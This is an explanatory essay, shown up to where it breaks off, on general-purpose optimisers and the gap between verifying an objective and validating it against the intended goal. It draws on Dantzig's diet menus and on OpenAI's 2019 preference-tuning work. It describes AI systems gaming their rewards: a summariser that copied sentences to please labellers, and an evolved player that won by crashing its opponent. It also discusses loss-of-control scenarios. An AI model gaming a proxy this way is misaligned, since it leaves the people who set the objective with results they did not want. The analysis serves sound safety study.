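# Optimisers that accept any objective, and whether anything checks the objective

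## What an optimiser is given and what it does with it

Mathematical optimisation is the search for the best member of a set, where "best" means having the lowest or highest value of some number. The set may hold aeroplane wings, delivery routes, molecules, or the possible settings of a neural network's billions of adjustable weights. The number is one that a computer can calculate or a person can measure, such as fuel burnt, miles driven or mistakes made on a test. Mathematicians and engineers have built general procedures for this search, and a few ideas recur almost everywhere the procedures are used. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) describes the same basic calculation in supply-chain management, financial derivative pricing, traffic-light control and AI training.

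Optimisers are easy to apply to different problems because they work the same way whatever the number they optimise represents. For the same reason, in their basic form they don't check whether that number represents the right thing. Researchers disagree about how much this matters as optimisers get stronger.

A *candidate* is one possible answer from the set. The *objective* is the rule that assigns each candidate its number. Depending on the field, people call that number a score, cost, loss, fitness or reward. Whether they want it low or high is a matter of convention, since multiplying by −1 turns one into the other. An *optimiser* is a procedure that searches for candidates that do well on the objective. Hansen (2016) sets up the task in much this way in *The CMA Evolution Strategy*, and measures the effort of a search by the number of times the procedure evaluates the objective. The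 *evaluator* is the program, model or person that produces each evaluation. A method's *search power* is how good a score it reaches on a given objective with a given number of evaluations.

None of these definitions includes what the people using the optimiser want, which is the *intended goal*. An objective that stands in for that goal, and may differ from it, is a *proxy*. Most objectives of practical interest are proxies, because goals like "a good summary" or "a healthy diet" have no ready-made formula. Hansen remarks in a footnote that knowledge of the underlying problem may well enter through the composition of the objective. In the basic set-up, almost the only other way to supply that knowledge is through the choice of which candidates to allow and how to describe them.

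### Verification and validation

Suppose a woman measures an alcove at 80 centimetres and orders a shelf of that length. The carpenter cuts the shelf and measures it to confirm that it is 80 centimetres long. This is *verification*, checking that a candidate meets the stated objective. When she tries the shelf in the alcove, it does not fit, because the alcove narrows to 78 centimetres at the back. Her test is *validation*, checking that the stated objective matches the intended goal. The shelf would not have fitted even if a better saw had brought it closer to 80 centimetres.

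The same gap appeared in an early attempt at OpenAI to train language models from human ratings, described in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Paid labellers picked the best of several machine-written summaries, a second model learned to predict their picks, and the researchers then trained the summariser to score well on those predictions. The labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written reference summaries 96% of the time on Reddit posts and 84% of the time on news articles. But the model had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on the Reddit posts and 98% of the time on the news articles.

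The instructions had told labellers to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but had not mentioned copying. The researchers concluded that the quality they wanted the model to learn differed from what the labellers were judging, and they suspected that some labellers looked mainly for copied text because that is quick to check. The votes still measured something real, which the researchers found by reading 30 summaries from each set themselves. They judged 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries to be accurate, compared with 8 and 19 for a model that had learned from human-written summaries and paraphrased badly.

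### Gradient descent

Gradient descent, evolutionary search, Bayesian optimisation and reinforcement learning are all *objective-agnostic*: they run unchanged on any objective that supplies the signal the method needs. This generality is almost part of the definition of an optimisation algorithm. Chewi (2026), in *Lectures on Optimization*, notes that any single function has a perfect algorithm that just prints the answer, but that algorithm is useless for every other function. Theorists therefore count a procedure as sensible only if it succeeds across a class of functions, with no information about which one it has been given except what it collects by querying. The four methods differ in the information they have to collect.

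Gradient descent needs slopes. If one number $x$ describes a candidate, the derivative of the objective at $x$ measures how fast the objective rises as $x$ increases. If many numbers describe it, the gradient $\nabla f(x)$ is the list of all those derivatives, and it points in the direction of steepest rise. The method steps the other way:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n - h\,\nabla f(x_n)$$

where $h$, the step size, is a number the user picks.

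An optimiser minimising $(x-3)^2$, which is smallest at $x = 3$, might start at $x = 0$ with a step size of 0.1. The derivative is $2(x-3)$, which is −6 at $x = 0$. The first step therefore moves $x$ to $0 - 0.1 \times (-6) = 0.6$ and lowers the objective from 9 to 5.76. Each further step covers a fifth of the remaining distance to 3, so $x$ is about 2.68 after ten steps and about 2.97 after twenty.

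Chewi proves a guarantee for this, called the descent lemma. If the objective's upward curvature never exceeds $\beta$ and the step size $h$ is at most $1/\beta$, every step lowers the objective by at least $h/2$ times the squared length of the gradient. In the example $\beta$ is 2, so any step size up to 0.5 works, and the guaranteed drop on the first step is $0.05 \times 36 = 1.8$ (the actual drop was 3.24). The lemma doesn't guarantee that the method reaches the best point overall, because the slope only describes the function near the current point. If the function is convex, meaning roughly bowl-shaped, a point where the slope is zero is the global minimum. Otherwise it may just be the bottom of a nearby dip.

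In a neural network, the candidate is the full list of weights. Software computes the derivative for every weight by applying the chain rule backwards through the network, a procedure called backpropagation. Every operation between the weights and the final score therefore needs a usable derivative. A score that counts correct answers does not have one, because a slight change to a weight usually leaves the count unchanged. The derivative is then zero, so the method cannot tell which way to adjust the weight.

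### Evolutionary search

Evolutionary search doesn't use slopes. In the version Hansen describes, each step starts with mutation, which draws a batch of candidates at random from a bell-shaped distribution around the current best guess. The evaluator scores the candidates and the procedure ranks them. Selection then takes a weighted average of the top few as the new best guess. The full method also adjusts the width and shape of the distribution as it goes, so that it samples more widely in directions that have led to better scores.

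Suppose the optimiser starts from a guess of 0 on the same objective, and its four random draws are −1.0, −0.2, 0.5 and 1.5. Their scores are 16, 10.24, 6.25 and 2.25. The optimiser keeps the two draws with the lowest scores and averages them with equal weight, which moves the guess to 1.0.

That step used only the order of the scores, not their sizes. *LM-CMA* (2015) states that methods that only compare candidates perform the same whether the user minimises $f$, $f^3$ or any other rescaling that preserves the order. Gradient descent is much more sensitive to rescaling. The cube of $(x-3)^2$ still has its minimum at 3, but its derivative at 0 is −1,458, so a step size of 0.1 moves $x$ from 0 to 145.8. A smaller step size would fix this, but someone has to choose it. An evolutionary method that uses only ranks can work with an evaluator who can say only which of two candidates is better.

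Some evolutionary methods do use the sizes of the rewards. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) used one to fine-tune language models of up to eight billion parameters. They made 30 copies of a model, added different random noise to all the parameters of each copy, and had each copy answer the training questions. They then rescaled the 30 rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, multiplied each copy's noise by its rescaled reward, and added the average of the results to the original parameters. This moves the parameters towards noise that earned above-average rewards and away from noise that earned below-average ones. They tested the method on a number puzzle (make 950 out of 100, 50, 6 and 3, for instance), and the only feedback was a reward for the response as a whole. One three-billion-parameter model went from 10.0% to 60.5% accuracy, compared with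 32.5% for the best reinforcement-learning run.

Many people had assumed that random perturbation would be hopeless with billions of parameters, and these results count against that, at least for fine-tuning a model that has already learned a great deal. The appeal is that the objective can be nearly anything. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), the score depends on how two separate outputs of a model relate to each other, its direct answer and a "meta" answer. Standard gradient methods had trouble with that relationship, so the researchers turned to evolution strategies. (The mutations need not be random noise either; a language model can propose them.)

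### Bayesian optimisation

Thirty evaluations per step is a lot if each one takes a day in a laboratory. Bayesian optimisation is meant for objectives that are slow to evaluate. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (Frazier, 2018) describes the usual setting, in which each evaluation takes minutes or hours, a few hundred evaluations at most are possible, no derivatives are available, and there are typically no more than about 20 adjustable inputs. Engineers have used the method since the 1960s to design physical systems, and researchers later used it to choose experiments in materials and drug design and to tune the settings of machine-learning software.

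The method uses extra computation to reduce the number of measurements needed. It begins with a few measured points, often picked at random, and fits a statistical model to them, nearly always a Gaussian process. For any candidate $x$, this model gives a predicted score $\mu_n(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_n(x)$. The standard deviation is zero at measured points (if the measurements are free of noise) and grows with distance from them, on the assumption that nearby candidates have similar scores.

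Next comes the choice of where to measure. Say the aim is a high score and the best so far is $f_n^*$. Measuring at $x$ will improve on that by $f(x) - f_n^*$ if the result is higher, and by nothing if it is lower. The most common rule is to measure wherever the average of this quantity, under the fitted model, is largest:

$$\mathrm{EI}_n(x) = \mathbb{E}_n\big[\max(f(x) - f_n^*,\, 0)\big]$$

This average is the expected improvement. Because the model's prediction at each point is a normal distribution, it equals $\Delta\,\Phi(\Delta/\sigma) + \sigma\,\varphi(\Delta/\sigma)$, where $\Delta$ is the predicted gain $\mu_n(x) - f_n^*$, $\sigma$ is $\sigma_n(x)$, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function.

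Suppose the best result so far is 10. The model predicts 10.5 at setting A, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 9 at setting B, with a standard deviation of 3. The expected improvement is 0.50 at A and about 0.76 at B, so the method measures B, even though the predicted result there is worse than the current best. B might be much better, and if it is worse, the user loses one measurement. The method then refits the model with the new result and repeats the process.

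The fitted model approximates the objective, and the objective may itself be a proxy for something else. New measurements keep correcting the model, but they can't correct a mismatch between the objective and what it stands for, because they measure only the objective.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning improves a *policy*, a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The system acts and then receives a reward. The aim is to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ to raise the average reward, which is difficult because the reward may come from a game, a simulator or a person, none of which provides a derivative.

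The policy-gradient formula gets round this. Write $p(x;\theta)$ for the probability that the policy takes action $x$, and $f(x)$ for the reward that follows. The average reward is the sum over actions of $p(x;\theta)f(x)$. The parameters appear only in the probabilities, so differentiating leaves the reward alone and gives the sum of $f(x)\nabla_\theta p(x;\theta)$. The derivative of a logarithm lets one rewrite $\nabla_\theta p$ as $p\,\nabla_\theta \log p$, and the sum becomes an average again:

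$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\,\nabla_\theta \log p(x;\theta)\big]$$

An optimiser can estimate an average by sampling. It lets the system act many times, multiplies each reward by the gradient of the log-probability of the action that earned it, and takes the mean of the results.

For example, a policy with one parameter, $\theta$, might choose between two buttons, pressing the left one with probability $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. At $\theta = 0$ that probability is 50%, and the gradient of its logarithm is 0.5. The policy presses left and receives a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, $\theta$ rises to 0.5 and the probability of pressing left rises to 62%. If the reward had been −1, $\theta$ would have fallen to −0.5 and the probability to 38%.

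The reward enters this calculation only as a number. Mohamed and colleagues call the estimator general-purpose because it uses only the final value of the score and requires no assumptions about how that value was produced. The policy must be differentiable, but a neural network is. Policy gradients can therefore train a network with a non-differentiable score, even just a mark of "right" or "wrong" on a finished answer, whereas plain gradient descent cannot.

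The drawback is a noisy gradient estimate. In each sample, the action is credited or blamed for the whole score, including parts it did not affect. In one example that Mohamed and colleagues work through, the variance of the estimate grows with the square of the number of terms in the score. Practitioners reduce the variance by taking many samples. They also subtract a constant from every reward, which can reduce the variance without changing the average gradient.

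### What "black-box" means

Hansen defines black-box optimisation as the case where the only accessible information about the objective is the scores of the candidates tried so far. Evolutionary search and Bayesian optimisation meet this definition. Policy gradients meet it for the reward, because only the policy is differentiated. People often call all of these methods black-box optimisers, but gradient descent does not meet the definition, because it uses derivatives, which give more information than a score. In a neural network, the software can only get a derivative by working through the loss function step by step.

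Optimisation theorists use "black-box" more loosely. In their model, due to Nemirovski and Yudin, an algorithm submits points to an "oracle" and gets back local information. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yu. E. Nesterov's work, counts an oracle as black-box whether it returns the value alone, the value and gradient, or the value, gradient and second derivatives. Chewi also uses the term this way and treats gradient descent as a standard example. Under either usage, the method receives no information about why anyone chose the objective.

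Being able to run on any objective is also a much weaker property than being able to do well on every one. Chewi gives a theorem for functions of $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1, when all one knows is that the score changes by at most $L$ times the largest change in any input. Any deterministic method that uses only scores then needs, in the worst case, at least $\lfloor L/2\varepsilon \rfloor^d$ evaluations to get within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is 100 evaluations for two inputs and a hundred billion billion for twenty. Variants of the theorem hold for methods that also use gradients. When these methods succeed on problems with billions of parameters, it is because those problems are far easier than the worst case.

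### Reversing the sign

If a typing error puts a minus sign in front of the earlier example, $(x-3)^2$, the derivative at 0 becomes +6, and the same line of code with the same step size moves $x$ to −0.6. The program raises no error. The next step takes $x$ to −1.32, and after twenty steps $x$ is about −112, with each step larger than the last.

Anyone watching only the objective would see steady progress, since it fell from −9 to −12.96 on the first step, a bigger drop than in the correct version. The descent lemma also covers this run because the reversed function meets the curvature condition. The evolutionary method would follow the reversed objective too, keeping −1.0 and −0.2 from the same four draws and moving its guess to −0.6. Eventually the numbers would grow too large for the computer to hold and the run would crash. That might alert somebody, but the crash would result from the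 size of the numbers, not from any check of the answer against 3.

A version of this happened in the OpenAI project that produced the copying summariser. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* describes a code change that flipped the sign of the reward during a run meant to produce positive, happy text. This would normally have produced gibberish, which is easy to spot. But the bug also flipped the sign of a penalty meant to keep the text close to ordinary language, so the model optimised for negative sentiment while its output stayed fluent. Labellers had been told to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, so the reversed reward favoured it, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening it had to continue was innocent.

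The researchers were asleep while this happened and discovered it only after training had finished. They called the result "maximally bad output" and suggested that a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any worker halt the production line, would have prevented it. The people rating text for the project had no such mechanism; they could lower a score, but doing so made the output worse.

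### Dantzig's diet

In 1947 the mathematician George Dantzig proposed the simplex method, a procedure for linear programming, where the objective and all the constraints are weighted sums. The method finds the exact optimum, so a strange answer cannot be the result of a weak search.

One of the first tests of the simplex method was a diet problem. In 1945 the economist George Stigler had looked for the cheapest combination of 77 foods that would meet a list of nutritional requirements, and by clever trial and error he got the cost down to $39.93 a year. Dantzig (1990) recalls in *The Diet Problem* that nine clerks with desk calculators spent about 120 man-days running the simplex method on Stigler's data and arrived at $39.69. In passages quoted by the blog Conversable Economist, Stigler warned that nobody recommended these diets for anyone, and explained that professional dieticians' cheap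 diets cost two or three times as much because they allowed for taste, variety and custom.

In the early 1950s Dantzig was working at the RAND Corporation in California when his doctor told him to lose weight. He decided to let a computer choose his meals. He reasoned that people on diets are always hungry, so this time he ignored cost and chose to maximise the feeling of being full. As a proxy for fullness, he used the weight of each food minus the weight of the water in it. He capped the diet at 1,500 calories a day, kept the nutritional requirements, and had data on more than 500 foods punched onto cards for RAND's IBM 701. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought he was crazy and told him that one solves models to make schedules for other people.

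Dantzig told his wife Anne that he would eat whatever the machine printed, starting with supper that night. The first menu struck her as a bit weird but conceivable until he read out the last item, 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source had listed vinegar as a weak acid with a water content of zero, so the objective, which was meant to measure how full he would feel, counted the full weight of every gallon. The source presumably also listed almost no calories for vinegar, or the 1,500-calorie cap would have ruled out anything like 500 gallons. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and struck it out.

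The next day's menu looked plausible except that it called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. The following morning Dantzig tried four of them in a cup of hot water and had to spit it out because it was pure brine. He rang his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, and the doctor replied that none was needed because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig then put an upper bound of three cubes a day into the model. He writes that this was how upper bounds on variables in linear programming began.

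The next menu called for two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that Dantzig would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and offered to buy some finely milled bran and limit him to a couple of cupfuls. After he added a bound on bran, the next menu was almost identical, except that two pounds of blackstrap molasses replaced the bran, apparently because the two have similar nutrients. Dantzig records no bound on molasses. By then Anne had had enough. She told him that the computer's menus contained some good ideas and that she was putting him on her own diet. He lost 22 pounds on it.

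He was telling this story nearly forty years later and enjoying it, so the exact gallons may not be reliable. The mechanism is simple arithmetic, though, and the rounds went wrong for different reasons. The vinegar came from a false entry in a table. The bouillon appeared because the nutritionists had left out a requirement that any human reader would have assumed. The data on bran and molasses may have been correct, and the fault was treating dry weight as fullness. Capping the bran didn't correct that fault, so the optimum moved to the nearest substitute, molasses.

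Every menu would have passed verification, because each maximised the stated objective under the stated limits. Every correction came from a person looking at the answer. Dantzig balked at the vinegar and tasted the broth, and Anne pictured the bran. The simplex method could not have made these corrections, because nothing in the program represented taste or danger.

Dantzig could also spot the flaws easily because the answers were ridiculous. Nobody needs expertise to reject a menu with 200 bouillon cubes, but one with six would probably have been served. Conversable Economist points out that results can be deeply flawed in ways far less obvious than his.

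## The case that search improves without a check on the goal

One can turn Dantzig's trouble with his menus into a general argument about optimisers:

1. An optimiser's only contact with its objective is through the scores or gradients it receives.
2. So nothing in the method distinguishes a right objective from a wrong one.
3. An advance in search applies to a whole class of objectives at once, whereas people have to repeat validation for each use.
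4. People adopt general methods because they can move them to a new problem without redesigning them.
5. So search outruns validation, and people push harder and harder on objectives that nobody has properly checked.

Steps 1 and 2 are close to pure logic. The other three are empirical claims about how research advances and how organisations behave, so they could be false even though the first two hold. No single author makes the whole argument. Some researchers who worry about reinforcement learning state the first two steps outright, and writers on automation and optimisation since the mathematician Norbert Wiener in 1960 have argued for parts of the rest.

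### Identical scores, different goals

Suppose two clinics buy the same scheduling program and set it to minimise the average wait. Each has three appointments, which will take 5, 10 and 60 minutes. The program schedules the shortest first, so the waits are 0, 5 and 15 minutes, an average of under 7. Starting with the longest would raise the average to about 42. The schedule is fine for the first clinic, which gives travel vaccinations and whose 60-minute appointment is a large family. The second clinic is an emergency department, where the same schedule makes a man having a heart attack wait 15 minutes because treating him will take the longest.

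Both copies of the program received the same numbers, so both produced the same schedule. A more capable program would have done the same. If a method receives only scores or slopes, it runs identically in two situations that differ only in what people want, so it can't flag a problem in one without flagging it in the other.

Optimisers do give some warnings. A linear-programming solver reports when no answer satisfies all the limits, or when the score can improve without end, and either message often exposes a missing limit or a reversed sign. But these messages appear only when the problem has no best answer. The program found the best answer to the emergency department's problem, so it gave neither warning.

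OpenAI's reversed reward, which turned a request for cheerful text into its opposite, shows how exact the symmetry can be. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the quantity to maximise for a piece of text $y$ is

$$R(y) = r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\rho(y)}$$

where $r(y)$ is the reward, $\rho(y)$ is the probability that the original model writes $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the probability that the trained model writes it, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting away from the original. The best possible trained model has a simple form:

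$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y) \propto \rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose $\beta$ is 1 and the original model is equally likely to write two continuations of a story, a happy one with a reward of 2 and a bleak one with a reward of −2. The best trained model writes the happy one 98% of the time. The bug in effect replaced $r$ with $-r$ and left the penalty working, so the best model now writes the bleak one 98% of the time. The average reported reward (about 1.9) and the distance from the original model would be the same in both runs. Real rewards are less tidy, but someone watching only those two numbers would still have had little evidence of the bug. A company that makes drug-discovery software once deliberately reversed the sign of the toxicity penalty in its molecule generator, and within six hours the program had proposed a large number of highly toxic compounds.

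Researchers who worry about reinforcement learning argue that the problem remains even when the system in training is intelligent enough to understand what its programmers meant, because the reward is a piece of computer code and no step of the training procedure refers to the programmers' intentions. They often cite a graduate student who used an evolutionary algorithm to breed a player of five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. The algorithm produced a player that made moves so far away that the opposing program crashed, which counted as a win. Their claim is about AI that chooses its actions mainly through reinforcement learning and planning. They mostly exempt today's language models, on the grounds that those get most of their behaviour from imitating human text, though not everyone agrees with that distinction.

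### One algorithm for every linear program

Linear programming, the kind of problem Dantzig was solving, supplied a very clean case of a general advance in November 2026. Sophie Huiberts, who researches the subject, likes to write every linear program in a single form. Huiberts, in *Principles for Teaching Linear Programming*, gives it as

$$\text{maximise } c^{\mathsf T}x \quad \text{subject to } Ax \le b$$

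In Dantzig's diet, $x$ lists the amount of each food, $c$ lists how filling a unit of each food is, and $A$ and $b$ give the limits on calories and nutrients. The objective, $c$, is input data, just as $A$ and $b$ are.

On 24 November OpenAI released a "strongly polynomial" algorithm for linear programming, one of several AI-driven results that Kalai (2026) describes in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*. The number of operations such an algorithm needs is bounded by a polynomial in $n$, the number of constraints, and $d$, the number of unknowns. Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, explains that an older algorithm, Khachiyan's ellipsoid method, also solves any linear program, but its polynomial bound depends on $L$ as well, the number of bits needed to write down $A$, $b$ and $c$. Theorists disliked the dependence on $L$.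 If Dantzig had recorded fullness to twelve decimal places instead of three, the bound would have been higher, even though the foods and the limits were the same.

The guarantee holds for every possible $A$, $b$ and $c$, so it holds for Dantzig's problem with the false entry for vinegar, with a correct entry, and with every sign in $c$ reversed. It provides no evidence about whether dry weight is a good measure of fullness, and anyone who wants to know that still has to feed people and ask them how full they feel.

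OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, released on the same day, is a negative result that is just as general. The textbook simplex method moves along the edges of a many-sided solid from corner to corner, and the disproof gives a family of solids in which the shortest route between some corners grows faster than any polynomial. This rules out a polynomial-time version of the textbook method. Because the solid's shape depends only on $A$ and $b$, the obstacle exists before anyone chooses an objective. Huiberts expects little practical effect, because the smallest such solid has around $10^{10^{19}}$ dimensions and real solvers use tricks that the textbook method leaves out. The positive result is a worst-case guarantee, so it doesn't by itself make solvers faster either.

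Checking an objective is different work from searching, and in OpenAI's 2019 project people had to repeat it when the task changed. The project used one language model and one reinforcement-learning algorithm for four tasks: cheerful continuations of stories, vividly descriptive ones, summaries of news articles and summaries of Reddit posts. Moving the search from stories to summaries mostly meant changing a few settings, such as the batch size and the learning rate. For the stories, 5,000 human comparisons were enough, and more made little difference. The summaries took up to 60,000, with new instructions and examples for the labellers, who still rewarded copying.

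The labellers did not reliably share the researchers' taste. When picking the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with the hired labellers only 38% of the time on cheerfulness and 46% on Reddit summaries. Guessing would give 25%. The researchers also called it "perilous" to have the same pool of labellers judge the finished model, since a good result would show only that the model had learned to satisfy that pool.

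Still, one can overstate the contrast. The new algorithm doesn't help with nonlinear problems, and many advances in search are specific to one field. Validation has general methods too. A randomised trial works in much the same way for any drug, and asking people to compare two outputs works for any kind of text. Where many people share an objective, one good check can serve them all. But the result of a check usually doesn't carry over. Copying an algorithm takes almost no effort, whereas an emergency department that wants to know whether shorter waits mean healthier patients has to collect data on its own patients.

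### Why people reach for a general method

According to *Optimization's Neglected Normative Commitments* (Laufer, Gilbert and Nissenbaum, 2023), optimisation spread partly because it is abstract. Once somebody has described a decision as variables, an objective and constraints, the methods no longer depend on what the decision is about. During the Second World War, mathematicians and economists in the United States and the Soviet Union began to use this approach on problems as different as wood production and the allocation of air forces.

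In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that a century of technology rests on what he calls the "standard model", in which people define the objective and the machine works out how to achieve it. He traces the idea to Aristotle, who wrote that we deliberate about means and not about ends. AI inherited the model, as did related fields. Control theorists minimise cost functions, operations researchers maximise rewards, statisticians minimise expected loss, and economists maximise utility, welfare or profit.

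In Russell's view this works in a laboratory or on a chessboard, where the objective comes with the game. Elsewhere he sees very little chance that people can specify what they want completely and correctly. The right medical treatment, for instance, depends on the preferences of patients, relatives, doctors, insurers and taxpayers, which nobody knows at the start of a case. He finds it odd that AI researchers in the 1980s stopped assuming that a machine would know the state of the world, or the effects of its actions, and yet mostly went on assuming that it would know the objective. (His own proposal is to build machines that are uncertain about it.)

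This is good evidence that many fields use the same approach, but weaker evidence about why. People may use general optimisers simply because the results are good, and fitting a problem to one can take a lot of work. For example, Laufer and colleagues note that the objective that best matches reality may have many separate peaks or no usable derivative, in which case modellers often replace it with one that a standard solver can handle. They add that people in machine learning sometimes pick a measure of error just because it is easy to compute with.

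Such a choice can matter a good deal. Suppose a courier's last five deliveries took 20, 22, 24, 26 and 58 minutes, and the firm wants one estimate to show customers. Minimising the squared errors gives the mean, 30 minutes. Minimising the absolute errors gives the median, 24 minutes. Squared error is a natural default because its derivative is convenient, but it leads the firm to promise 30 minutes when four of the five deliveries took 26 minutes or less. The firm might prefer the longer estimate if customers dislike late parcels more than early ones, but it may never have considered the question.

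So step 4 needs an amendment. People do avoid redesigning the method, but sometimes they do it by redesigning the objective. If anything, this strengthens the argument, because some objectives then differ from the intended goal for reasons unrelated to that goal.

### Whether checking falls behind

None of this proves that validation gets left behind. The people who think it does give quite different reasons.

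Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, gave speed as his reason. He discusses programs for playing draughts that kept a record of past games and adjusted the weight they gave to things like captured pieces and mobility to fit the games that ended in wins. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such a program could beat the person who had written it. Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand any machine they can build, but he worried that they might understand it only long after it had finished its task, just as a driver who sees a wall and brakes may still hit it. He argued that to avoid disaster, our understanding of our machines has to develop at the same pace as their performance.

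Wiener added that an off switch is not enough. People with locomotor ataxia may have healthy muscles but can't stand up, because they get no signals from their muscles and tendons about the position of their limbs. Likewise, someone may be able to stop a machine but lack the information to know when. Wiener imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. By the time its owner learns that he should have halted production six months earlier, the warehouse is full of bottles he can't sell, and he goes bankrupt.

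The factory's owner can easily catch the problem by counting his unsold bottles every week. Wiener's more troubling example is a learning machine that decides when to launch a nuclear attack. Nobody can train it on real nuclear wars, since enough of them to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. The programmers would have to use a war game as a proxy, and only a real war could fully validate it. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win what Wiener called a "nominal victory on points" while sacrificing national survival. This is a real limit on checking, but it comes from the nature of nuclear war and would apply to a slow machine as well as a fast one.

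Laufer and colleagues divide the use of optimisation into modelling, measurement, computing and application, and they observe that much of the research concerns computing, which covers how to solve a given problem or get near the solution. Researchers doing this work assume that somebody can define and measure the quantities involved. Measurement, Laufer and colleagues write, is "notably far afield from academic research related to optimization". For example, a delivery company planning its routes might assume that each lorry covers a fixed number of miles per gallon, although the true figure depends on speed, traffic lights and the grade of fuel. The solver's route is then guaranteed to be optimal only under that assumption, and may not be optimal for the company's actual lorries.

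They support this description with examples and references rather than counts of papers or budgets. The description also covers only one side of a division of labour. Statisticians study measurement error, and the company's drivers know that hills use more fuel. Optimisation researchers can safely ignore measurement if other people handle it and the two groups talk to each other.

In *What failure looks like*, the OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano (2019) compares persuading a voter called Bob with helping him. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many ways of persuading him and keep whatever works. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants can't use trial and error, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Christiano thinks the same difference applies to most of what people care about. For example, reported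 crimes are easier to measure than crimes prevented, and wealth on paper is easier to measure than actual control over resources.

Institutions already favour goals that are easy to measure. In his view, machine learning will widen the gap between these and goals that are hard to measure, because it can try an enormous number of strategies. At first people will cope by noticing bad results, improving the proxies and adding restrictions, much as Dantzig did when he capped the bouillon cubes. Eventually the systems become too complicated for people to work out the patches by reasoning. They then have to find patches by trial and error, which also requires something easy to measure. A police force that set out to reduce complaints ends up suppressing them. People get richer for some time, they argue about whether anything is wrong, and countries that slow down fall behind the others.

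Christiano presents this as a possible failure, not as his main forecast. In the comments under the essay, he writes that his median expectation is that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. He gives reasons for the scenario but no data, and it depends heavily on when human patching stops working. If patching never stops working, the result is roughly the situation in organisations today, with imperfect targets and people who complain about them.

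### The missing failures

If optimisers have been spreading since the 1940s, history should contain many of these failures. The pseudonymous critic grue_slinky makes this point in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, posted on LessWrong, the forum where Christiano had posted his essay. The critic accepts that people apply every new method as widely as they can, but argues from Dantzig's diet that they normally notice quickly where a method fails and stop. Somebody around 1950 might have worried that machines built for arithmetic would make everyone forget about love, honour and justice, but people mostly used computers for problems they wanted to solve. The critic asks what makes modern machine learning different.

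The critic has two further objections and calls none of the three decisive. First, companies had already deployed a lot of machine learning by the end of the 2010s, but the critic saw no sign of the drift that Christiano describes and asked when it should become visible. Second, the critic doubts that ease of measurement is the most important limit, because deep learning also needs huge datasets. A country's GDP is easy to measure but provides at most a few hundred data points, so one could just as well predict that progress will favour subjects with plenty of data.

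One commenter replied that the scenario applies only when AI runs a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90%, which has no precedent. The same commenter expected AI to overcome its other limits, including the need for data, and thought that disputes about biased algorithms might be early evidence of the scenario, because nobody can directly measure whether a classifier is fair. Another commenter replied that Dantzig's computer only recommended menus, which he could reject, so exploring what the method could do was nearly free of risk. A system that acts on its own may do something unexpected before anybody has looked. Researchers who worry about reinforcement learning give a related explanation for the lack of serious harm so far. The program that won at noughts and crosses by crashing its opponent ran in a toy world, so its programmer could close the loophole and run it again.

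The distinction between advice and action is the most convincing of these replies. The 90% threshold is weaker, because it rules out past cases as evidence for the forecast as well as against it.

The commenter who distinguished advice from action also gave social media as an example of a failure that has already happened, citing Russell, who makes the same case in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. The algorithms that choose what users see typically maximise clicks or something similar. Russell argues that they learn both to find material that suits people's tastes and to make those tastes more predictable, because people with predictable tastes are easier to satisfy. If so, this is a proxy diverging from its goal on a very large scale. But Russell's source is a magazine article that he co-wrote, and he says only that the effect may be contributing to polarisation. The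 commenter also reports that Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, said the company had changed its approach some time before.

The historical record mostly contains failures that somebody noticed, so a shortage of recorded failures is only modest evidence that failures are rare. It is still some evidence, and a theory in which every quiet decade counts as a sign of hidden trouble would be impossible to test. A better test would require a field in which search came to need far fewer resources while somebody kept measuring the intended goal separately.

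In the comments on Christiano's essay, Carl Shulman, another researcher on AI risk, gave a different reason to doubt the slow drift. He expected one of two extremes. If people have AI systems that are fairly well aligned with what they want, he argued, they will immediately use them to build better-aligned ones and to undo harms such as the manipulation of users for clicks. If they have already lost the power to do that, they will go on to lose nearly all control.

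Shulman's first possibility is a problem for step 5. An optimiser that accepts any objective can search for cases in which a proxy and the intended goal disagree, so better search could also make validation easier. But somebody has to recognise the disagreements that the search finds. Anne Dantzig could see that two pounds of bran was a bad answer, even though she could never have solved the linear program that produced it. Christiano's pessimism depends on there being many important cases in which people could not recognise a bad answer even when shown it.

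## The case that search and goals cannot be cleanly separated

The five-step argument assumes that people build an optimiser first and give it a goal afterwards. Some critics disagree. They think that making a system good at something is largely the same work as making it aim at that thing, so its capability can't develop far without the goal.

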